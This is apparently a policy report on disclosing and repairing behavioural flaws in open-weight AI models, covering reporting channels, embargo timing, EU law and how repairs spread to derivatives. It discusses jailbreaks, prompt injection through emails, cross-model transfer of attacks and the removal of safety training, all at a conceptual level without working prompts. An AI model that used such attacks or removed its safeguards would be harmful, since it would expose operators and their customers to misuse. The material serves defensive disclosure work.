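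### Where to report a flaw in behaviour

Suppose instead that a researcher finds a wording that reliably gets an open-weight model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse. She needs a private way to report it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. About 36% of the companies had no channel for reporting flaws, compared with 8% of those that provide models.

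An address for reports is of little use if the company turns away reports of AI-specific problems. Only 18% of the companies mentioned such problems, and their policies differed on which ones counted.

| Kind of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Extraction (copying a private model) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (slipping instructions into what a model reads) | 10 | 4 |
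| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting round a model's refusals) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

Companies most consistently accept findings that concern their customers' data or their own property. Neither has much to do with an open-weight model, which anyone can copy and run without using the developer's servers. The researcher's finding is a jailbreak, and most policies that mention jailbreaks exclude them.

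Google justified this by writing that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. OpenAI excluded some problems because they "cannot be fixed directly". But Google has a separate channel for reports of abuse, and OpenAI has a form for reporting harmful content. Piao and colleagues counted Hugging Face among nine "active supporters" of AI reports because its policy invited reports of threats beyond those it listed.

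Piao and colleagues took their companies from product lists published by the research firm Gartner, so the sample includes many companies that never release weights and omits the hobbyists and universities that do. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems in more detail, but the only developers included were Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so we can't infer from it how a report about a Chinese open-weight model would be handled. They also consulted 49 experts, mostly at North American and European organisations.

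Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know about the existing channels for reporting flaws, even those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers often added to the confusion by having two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. Longpre and colleagues think this is one reason people post so many jailbreaks on social media. A jailbreak already posted there can't be under embargo, so a developer who receives a report needs to know whether the finder has published it. Companies and coordinators called this information critical, but only CERT/CC and Google asked for it on their forms.

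Reporters can't lawfully send some kinds of evidence to a private list. For example, if an image model produces sexual images of children, possessing or submitting the output may be a crime. Few of the 12 systems had any guidance for reporters about this.

### What counts as a flaw, and how serious is it?

An image library has a flaw if a crafted picture lets an attacker take over a program that uses it, whatever the library's maintainers intended. But a model's developer expects it to make some mistakes. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives the example of a spam filter. One missed message tells the developer very little, and even thousands might only call for more training data, but a simple method that reliably gets messages past the filter is worth reporting.

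Their proposal uses the model card to separate flaws from expected mistakes. The developer would state in the card what the model is for and what its known limitations are, and a flaw would be unexpected behaviour outside that description. A report would include sample inputs and the outputs the model should not have given. The developer would first check that the samples supported the report, then decide whether the behaviour contradicted the card. If the developer rejected the report, the finder could appeal to an independent panel.

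The panel matters most when nobody else can check the developer's answer. A company can change a hosted model at any time, and outsiders can then no longer reproduce the problem. With open weights, the finder and the panel can run the same version as the developer, so disputes about whether the behaviour occurs should be easier to settle, though the parties may still disagree about whether it is a flaw.

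If developers write the standard, they could avoid reports by promising very little. Cattell and colleagues contrast Meta's extensive card for Llama 2 with the sparse one for a model from the French company Mistral. Mistral meant its model as a base for other people's systems, which Cattell and colleagues think excludes many flaws from reporting. To limit such exclusions, they would add to the card any use that became common enough, even if the developer had not planned for it. That would help with popular models, but somebody would have to measure how people use copies running on their own machines.

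Cattell and colleagues tried a version of the scheme with government and industry partners at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2024. Participants received detailed model cards, wrote reports with statistical evidence and could take disputes to an independent panel. Longpre and colleagues regard this as proof that such evaluation can work on a large scale. However, the trial did not test secrecy, because the organisers planned to publish all the data.

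Companies have made no more progress in agreeing on how to rate severity. The LiteLLM score came from a system that the whole software industry uses, but only four of the nine active supporters in Piao and colleagues' study had published a severity scale for AI flaws. Bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, also indicate what companies consider serious. Among 33 programmes with public prices for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for ordinary flaws of similar severity, nine paid more than for most such flaws, and four paid less. Two companies might therefore disagree about whether the same jailbreak was urgent enough to justify an embargo.

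It is also unclear which model flaws can have a CVE number. MITRE, which manages the numbers, defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm a component's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A jailbreak of a model on the user's own computer arguably harms none of these. By 2024 Cattell and colleagues knew of only two CVE numbers that MITRE recognised for machine-learning systems. When a security company found a way past the malware detector Cylance, CERT/CC published a notice about it, but the flaw never got a number. Cattell and colleagues proposed a parallel catalogue for model flaws, so that people could refer to a flaw without having to fit it into MITRE's definition.

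### Finding the people to warn

Openwall's lists work partly because distributions are easy to identify, whereas people can build and publish derivative models without telling the original developer.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that would label each report with the models and kinds of harm it concerned, so that people could subscribe to the reports relevant to them. Meta, for instance, could subscribe to reports labelled "Llama 3.3", and government agencies to those about cybersecurity. If anyone could subscribe, attackers could too, and the warnings would effectively be public. Vetting subscribers would require a test like Openwall's, which few hobbyists with a derivative model would pass.

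The closest system now in operation is FLARE-AI, a reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built. It grew out of a 2024 workshop on independent AI evaluation, where participants asked for standard flaw reports and better ways to share them. A reporter fills in at least six fields and can then choose recipients from dozens of developers, government agencies and incident databases. When the reporter names the affected model, the system automatically adds the model's developer and other relevant organisations as recipients. FLARE-AI doesn't keep the report, so there is no central store of unrepaired flaws for an attacker to steal.

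Someone who finds a flaw in an open-weight model could report it to CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC staff review each report and, if they think it warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also issue CVE numbers and public notices. The university gives no example of a CVE number issued for a flaw purely in a model's behaviour, so it is unclear whether CERT/CC would issue one.

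Open-weight models now have a trusted coordinator because CERT/CC is involved. An older paper, *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems*, found no clear line of communication between the researchers who knew about flaws in machine-learning algorithms and the people who ran systems built on those algorithms. FLARE-AI provides one, at least for flaws reported through it.

Everyone on Openwall's lists accepts the same secrecy rules, but the organisations that receive reports of AI flaws have different terms for what they may publish or pass on. Some are public incident databases, which exist to make problems known. A reporter who sent a new jailbreak to a developer and to one of these databases on the same day might end the embargo without meaning to.

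FLARE-AI also does not reach everyone downstream. Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data. They also warn that small developers may find it harder than large ones to connect their systems to FLARE-AI. No study has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

### Setting a date and keeping to it

When researchers found a way to make ChatGPT repeat parts of its training data, they told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. Cattell and colleagues call this standard practice, and the wait is similar to the longest embargo OpenStack allows for software flaws. But OpenAI could change ChatGPT for everyone during those 90 days, while the developer of an open-weight model could at best have new weights ready for people to download.

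Some flaws would not be fixed even with a deadline. Cattell and colleagues would let a developer list problems that it cannot or does not intend to fix within the next year, and reports about those problems would be out of scope. Listing a problem on the model card makes it public, so users can at least decide not to rely on the model for anything sensitive.

Among the company policies Piao and colleagues studied, 65% of those that mention AI state how soon the company will respond, compared with 31% of those that don't. This commits the company to answering the person who found the flaw, but not to agreeing on a publication date.

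Companies also have little power to stop someone from publishing a flaw early. About 67% of the policies that mentioned AI offered researchers some form of legal protection, compared with 18% of those that didn't. A company could presumably withdraw that protection, or refuse to pay a bounty, if a finder broke its rules, but it has no such leverage over someone who never wanted a bounty. It could close the person's account if the model were hosted, but someone using a downloaded model may not have an account.

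CERT/CC advises against punishing suspected leakers of software flaws, so the lack of a sanction may matter less than the lack of a common agreement. An embargo breach is easy to recognise when everyone has agreed to the same date.

### One flaw in several developers' models

A single jailbreak may work on models from several companies. Researchers who found such a flaw have repeatedly asked Longpre and colleagues where to report it, and were often told they would have to use several systems. The forms range from 7 to 53 fields. A researcher who tells only one company can't count on it to warn the others, since there is little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, and a company may even gain if a rival's model stays vulnerable.

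CERT/CC can take over some of this work because it doesn't sell a model. But a neutral coordinator still has to choose a disclosure date, and developers may need very different amounts of time. For example, if a jailbreak works on three open-weight models, one developer might be able to release repaired weights in 3 weeks and another might need 10, while the third might have stopped maintaining its model.

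| Choice | Effect on the first model's users | Effect on the second model's users | Effect on the third model's users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish after 3 weeks | Can install the repair | Exposed for 7 weeks with no repair | No repair |
| Publish after 10 weeks | Wait 7 weeks longer than necessary | Can install the repair | No repair |
| First developer releases quietly after 3 weeks | Can install it, but may not know why they should | Depends on whether anyone works out what the repair is for | No repair |

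The last option is to fix the flaw quietly. Research on comparing models suggests that an outsider might still work out at least what the fix addressed. That would endanger the second developer's users even if the first developer's users were safe. OpenBSD's early fix for KRACK created the same problem among makers of Wi-Fi software.

Nobody has the authority to choose between these dates. CERT/CC can propose one, but each developer decides when to release its own weights, and the finder can publish at any time. Cattell and colleagues' panel would have some influence, since it could conclude that an out-of-scope problem was serious enough to make public. But they designed it to settle disputes between a finder and one developer, and a shared flaw would also involve disputes between developers.

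Researchers also disagree about whom disclosure is for. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a Stanford working paper, argued that applying ordinary cybersecurity policies to AI would make organisations more aware of weaknesses they were overlooking. *Securing AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed a larger change, with disclosures directed more towards users than vendors. It also recommended that disclosures include working attacks more often, because people running a machine-learning system may be unable to tell whether a flaw affects them without trying the attack.

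CSET's advice suits open-weight models in one respect, because users run their own copies and only they can add a filter or stop using the model. In the example, telling users is also the only way to help those with the third model. But publishing the attack to help them would also reveal it to everyone else, and the second developer would have no repair for another seven weeks. A coordinator could tell users which models were affected and withhold the wording of the jailbreak, much as kernel developers now publish a fix but keep the reproducer private. Users would then have to trust the warning without seeing the attack.

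### What European law adds

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to the *EU Cyber Resilience Act* page from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre. Manufacturers must report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are already exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* summary, they must send a warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notice within 72 hours. For an exploited flaw, they must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

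The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, explains that these reports go to ENISA and to the manufacturer's national incident response team, which shares them with its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. The national team may delay sharing a report in exceptional circumstances. Open-source "stewards" also have to report, to the extent that they are involved in developing a product, though the factsheet gives the September date only for manufacturers.

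These reports cover much less than the feed of security fixes that Kroah-Hartman told packagers to expect. A quiet fix for a flaw that nobody has exploited doesn't have to be reported, and the platform that receives the reports is designed to keep them confidential. The reports are therefore unlikely to reveal many quiet fixes, either to the distributions that miss them or to attackers.

It is harder to say whether the Act covers a flaw in a model's behaviour. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a law firm's account of the Commission's guidance, says that the Act applies to software that users obtain and run on their own systems, but not to software they only access remotely. A copy of LiteLLM on a customer's server fits the first description. A downloaded model also runs on the user's system, but this distinction doesn't settle whether a file of weights counts as software or whether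 a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability.

Even if both did, the duty would start only when a manufacturer learned of an attack or a severe incident. No one had used the researcher's jailbreak in an attack, so she and the developer she wrote to would still have to agree on whom to warn and when to publish.

The EU's AI Act separately requires incident reports for high-risk AI systems. Longpre and colleagues define an incident as an event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy, so a flaw that nobody has exploited would not count. FLARE-AI accepts reports of both flaws and incidents, but it does not prepare them in the form that the EU's AI Office or national regulators require. A company with a legal duty to report must therefore get a suitable report to them another way.

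## Whom does a patched model protect, and whom could an early trace endanger?

A leaked software fix does harm because people who would soon have been safe are still running the flawed program. In the invented image library, an attacker who read the fix on 8 March had 24 days before half of users had updated. An early trace of a model's repair can do the same kind of harm only if people are still running the flawed weights and would replace them with a version that protects somebody from the attack.

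### How long do old weights stay in use?

Old weights can stay in use indefinitely because nobody can recall them or, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), ensure that every copy receives safety updates. It is harder to find out how many people still run them.

Download counts are a poor guide to how much older models are used. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Models from before 2023 had a disproportionate share, which the paper attributes to outdated software that keeps fetching the same model without using it. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads the old model OPT-125M for its automatic tests. The paper's main rankings therefore count only downloads in a model's first year, which excludes these automatic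 downloads of older models but also downloads by people who still use them.

Internet scans come closer, because they find models that somebody has installed. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes 293 days of scanning for publicly reachable servers that run Ollama, a popular program for using downloaded models. Across 175,108 servers, the Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families ranked first, second and third throughout. But a family name doesn't distinguish an original release from a patched one, so the steady ranking shows only that operators stayed with the same families. People who leave a server publicly reachable may also be less careful than most about updates.

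The code of projects that use models gives a better idea of how often developers replace one. In *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) compared 2,814 pairs of consecutive releases from 310 open-source projects. Developers changed which models they used in 14.4% of the pairs and changed their software libraries in 38.1%. Almost 89% of the model changes were additions. Developers swapped one model for another in only 25 pairs, less than 1% of the total.

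These figures leave out new weights published under an old name, which many projects would pick up without any change to their code. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025), a study of 401 popular projects as of February 2024, found that only 47 (12%) specified a model version. Most of the others would presumably receive the latest weights the next time they downloaded the model. In *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025) found that 72 of 200 programs called a model by a name that let the provider change the model behind it, but their study covered hosted models as well as downloadable ones.

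A repair may therefore reach far more projects if the developer replaces the files under the old name than if it releases the repaired model under a new one. Many projects could receive the replaced files without anyone deciding to install them, but every project would have to switch to a new model, and few do so at any given release. This is an inference from how projects refer to models, since none of these studies followed a real safety repair. Replacing the files also has a drawback, because retraining can change a model's behaviour in ways users don't expect and may not notice at once.

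### Do compressed copies and derivative models take up a repair?

Many people don't run the developer's own files. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One example, a Granite language model from IBM, had 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, and 13 of those were quantized versions, which store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The other 128 descended from two fine-tuned models.

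A repair to IBM's original would not change any of the 146. Someone would have to remake each one, and the work depends on how the derivative was made:

| Derivative | What its maker would have to do |
|---|---|
| Quantized copy | Convert the repaired weights again |
| Adapter | Test it with the repaired weights, and perhaps retrain it |
| Fine-tuned model | Repeat the fine-tuning from the repaired weights |
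| Merged model | Merge again, after checking whether the other source models have the same flaw |

A quantized copy should be the easiest to replace, since its maker only has to run a conversion program. The 128 later Granite derivatives would be harder to replace, because their makers would have to wait for updates to the two fine-tuned models they started from, or go back to IBM's version and redo the intermediate training themselves.

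Quantized copies matter because many people use them. Of the model formats SentinelLABS observed on the servers it scanned, 72% used 4 bits per number and 19% used 16. Intermediaries supply many of these files. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues found that lmstudio-community, a community group that repackages other developers' models, accounted for 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek, the largest original developer listed. Someone who downloads from an intermediary gets a repair only after the intermediary has converted it. Ajibode and colleagues found no ready-made tool for passing on updates even between a developer's own GitHub and Hugging Face pages, so people coordinate them by hand.

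No study has measured how many derivatives of a model adopt a fix to its behaviour. The closest figures are for unsafe files. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) tracked 16,977 models that a security scanner had flagged, mostly for dangers such as a file format that can run hidden code when opened. Despite the public warnings, code in 5,040 GitHub repositories still referred to flagged models. One flagged model, which classifies text as positive or negative, had 24 fine-tuned derivatives, of which only four had moved to a safer file format.

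The makers of the other 20 may never have heard of the warning or may have abandoned their models; Nguyen and colleagues didn't ask them. Some of the 5,040 repositories use a flagged model only for testing. Changing a file format is much simpler than repeating a model's training, so the figure of four out of 24 may overstate how many would adopt a repair to the weights.

Updates to the software that runs models seem to spread slowly too. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet daily for a year and recorded the version of Ollama on each open server. For five known security flaws, 0.43% to 2.90% of vulnerable addresses later showed a repaired version. Protection improved mainly because old addresses disappeared and new ones appeared running newer software.

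Operators probably upgraded more often than those percentages indicate. Half of the addresses answered on five days or fewer, which left little time to see an upgrade, and a server that changed its address while upgrading would have counted as a departure. The flaws were also in Ollama, not in any model's weights. Still, operators have a stronger reason to fix a server that a stranger could take over than a model that sometimes fails to refuse a request, so they are unlikely to update the model faster.

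### When the person running the model is the one misusing it

Slow updating makes a software leak worse because it leaves more people exposed to attack, whereas with an open-weight model the person who hasn't updated may be the attacker. Suppose a developer discovers on 20 May that an odd wording gets its model to help with fraud. An engineer describes the problem in a public training script on 1 June, and the developer publishes repaired weights on 15 June. A fraudster who has already downloaded the old weights can keep using them for years afterwards, so the repair protects the fraudster's victims only if the fraudster installs it.

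Casper and colleagues write that people who have a model's weights can undo its safety training, and that thousands of altered text models already exist. A fraudster who has one of these models doesn't need the odd wording, so the early trace on 1 June adds little to what they could already do.

The script may still add some risk. Some people who wouldn't go looking for an altered model would try a wording they read about, and the script would let them learn of it two weeks sooner. If the developer had never intended to explain the flaw, they might not have learned of it at all without the script. But then the victims' protection depended on permanent secrecy, and an embargo lasts only until the repair is ready, even though this repair doesn't make the victims safe.

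The *International AI Safety Report* describes broad agreement that people should judge open models by how much risk they add beyond existing alternatives. The same test suits an early trace. No study has applied it, so the conclusion that a leak adds little for this kind of misuse is an inference. The inference is fairly strong where altered versions of the model are easy to find, and weaker for a new model that nobody has altered yet.

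The argument changes if the person misusing the model doesn't control it. A company may run an open-weight model on its own servers and sell access to it. If the fraudster is a customer, the company can install the repaired weights, and the odd wording will stop working there. The fraudster could download the old version instead, but would need a computer powerful enough to run it. A repair protects more people in this case, and an early trace gives dishonest customers some extra days to use the wording.

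### When a third party attacks somebody else's service

Patching an open-weight model is most like patching ordinary software when the model runs in a service whose operator and users are both honest. Suppose a company uses an open-weight model to read its customers' emails and draft replies, and a flaw exposes the model to prompt injection by anyone who sends an email. The company doesn't want the flawed behaviour, so it benefits from updating as soon as it can.

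If the dates are the same as before and the company installs the repaired weights on 22 June, an attacker who understood the script on 1 June has 21 days to attack. Had the developer shown nothing before 15 June, the attacker would have had at most 7. The early trace adds the 14 days before the release, when the company has no repaired weights to install and can do least to protect itself.

| Who runs the model | Who causes the harm | What the repair does | What the early trace adds |
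|---|---|---|---|
| The misuser | The same person | Little, since they can keep the old copy | A head start on something they can do indefinitely |
| A company selling access | A dishonest customer | Stops the misuse on that service | Days in which the wording still works there |
| A company using the model for its own work | An outsider who attacks the company or its customers | Protects both | Days in which the attack still works |

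The extra days in the last two rows apply only if the attacker can identify the flaw from the trace. It is uncertain whether an attacker could do this from a change to weights, but it would be easier from a readable script.

Such an attack might harm many services. SentinelLABS found that more than 48% of the open Ollama servers offered tool-calling, which lets a model run functions in other software. A model that can only write text may give a customer a bad answer, while one with tools might send the customer's files to a stranger. SentinelLABS considers tool-calling combined with weak access controls the most severe risk on these servers. But the scan recorded how operators had set up the servers, not how often anyone had misled a model on one of them.

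Repairing a model may not help much if it runs on an open server. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that the security company Rapid7 scanned 7,675 open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026 and found signs of outside access on 4,209 (54.8%). Anyone who can reach such a server can load another model onto it, so an intruder who wanted the old behaviour could install the old weights. The operator can prevent this by closing the server to strangers. Rapid7's figure concerns open access, so it isn't evidence that intruders had exploited a flaw in any model.

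An operator who shuts strangers out and updates promptly is in much the same position as someone running ordinary software. The operator may even have more ways to respond before the patch arrives, such as removing the model's tools or adding a filter. Someone misusing the model would have no reason to do either. But the operator has to know about the problem first, and operators of open-weight models have no closed mailing list like Openwall's where they could learn of it.

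Operators would be difficult to find even with such a list. SentinelLABS could not classify the network behind 19% of the servers. Some operators may not know which models their own software contains, since 236 of the 401 projects in *Software Dependencies 2.0* named their models only in the source code. Operators of such software would have to search the code to learn whether a warning applied to them.

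### Could a repair to one model expose another?

If the same attack works on several models, an early trace can endanger people who have never used the model being patched. Models with a common ancestor are the obvious candidates for sharing a weakness. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced 109,211 models and found that 98,436 of them, about 90%, descended from 161 base models. One chain of descent was 40 steps long, although most models were within two steps of the start of theirs.

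Later training can remove a weakness or replace it with a different one, so models built from the same base don't necessarily share a flaw. However, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) studied 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and found that jailbreaks carried over more often between more similar models, though not reliably.

Attacks can also carry over between models from different companies. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested prompt injections against AI agents that carry out tasks on websites. When an injection succeeded against GPT-5, the most robust model tested, it also succeeded against the other models on the same task 82.5% of the time on average. When one succeeded against DeepSeek-R1, a weaker open-weight model, the average was 39.1%.

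Part of that difference is expected, because a model vulnerable to many attacks will be vulnerable to a large share of almost any selection of them. But the risk to someone running the weaker model is the same whatever the reason. If repairs followed the same pattern, attackers would learn more about other systems from a visible repair to a robust model than from a repair to a weak one. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may share fewer weaknesses, or different ones.

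The experiments also tested the second model with a complete attack that had worked on the first. Someone who reads a repair may learn only what it is about. To attack another model, they would have to rebuild a working attack from that hint, and that attack would also have to work on the other model. Researchers have measured how well attacks transfer between models, but nobody has tried to attack a second model starting from a developer's repair to the first.

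SentinelLABS argues that the open Ollama servers form a "monoculture", in which one flaw could affect a large share of them at once. Of these servers, 48% had models in the same 4-bit format. As a hypothetical example, SentinelLABS describes a problem in how compressed models handle certain pieces of text, but it doesn't report finding one. If such a flaw existed, a repair by one intermediary could alert attackers to the flaw in everyone else's copies.

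For derivative models, that danger might continue after the original developer announces the repair. Of 24 derivatives that inherited an unsafe file format, 20 were never rebuilt. If most makers also fail to rebuild after a safety repair, attackers could still exploit the flaw a year later, and an early trace would add two weeks to a much longer exposure. For services built on abandoned derivatives, whether anyone tells the operators to change models probably matters more than whether the repair leaked.

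### The case for letting outsiders see

Hiding a repair until release day also keeps it from people who could help. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, one benefit of open weights is that researchers can find flaws more easily. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, whose release let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the most capable of its time. A developer who publishes only a finished repair loses such researchers' advice on whether it works. Kernel developers test fixes in public mainly to get this kind of advice.

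Outsiders can sometimes make the repair themselves. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) presents an add-on for models that other people have fine-tuned. The researchers note that organisations often take such models from public sites without repeating the original safety training. They then have to decide whether to use, reject or patch a model, often with incomplete information about how its maker trained it. The study used well-documented derivatives with 1 to 2 billion parameters, typically three or four per base model, so they may not resemble the many derivatives with almost no documentation.

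Unlike a repair to the original weights, an add-on of this kind could protect models whose makers have stopped maintaining them, but only if operators hear about it and install it. Nobody has counted how often outsiders' findings lead to a repair that users adopt, so the argument for openness relies on examples and reasoning, as does most of the argument against early traces.

Like Linux distributions, the makers of derivatives need time to rebuild and test their own versions. If the developer keeps its work private until 15 June, they can't start until the day attackers can first compare the old and new weights. If the developer works in public from 1 June, they can start two weeks earlier, but so can attackers. A private warning would give them that extra time without giving it to attackers, provided the developer knew who the makers were.
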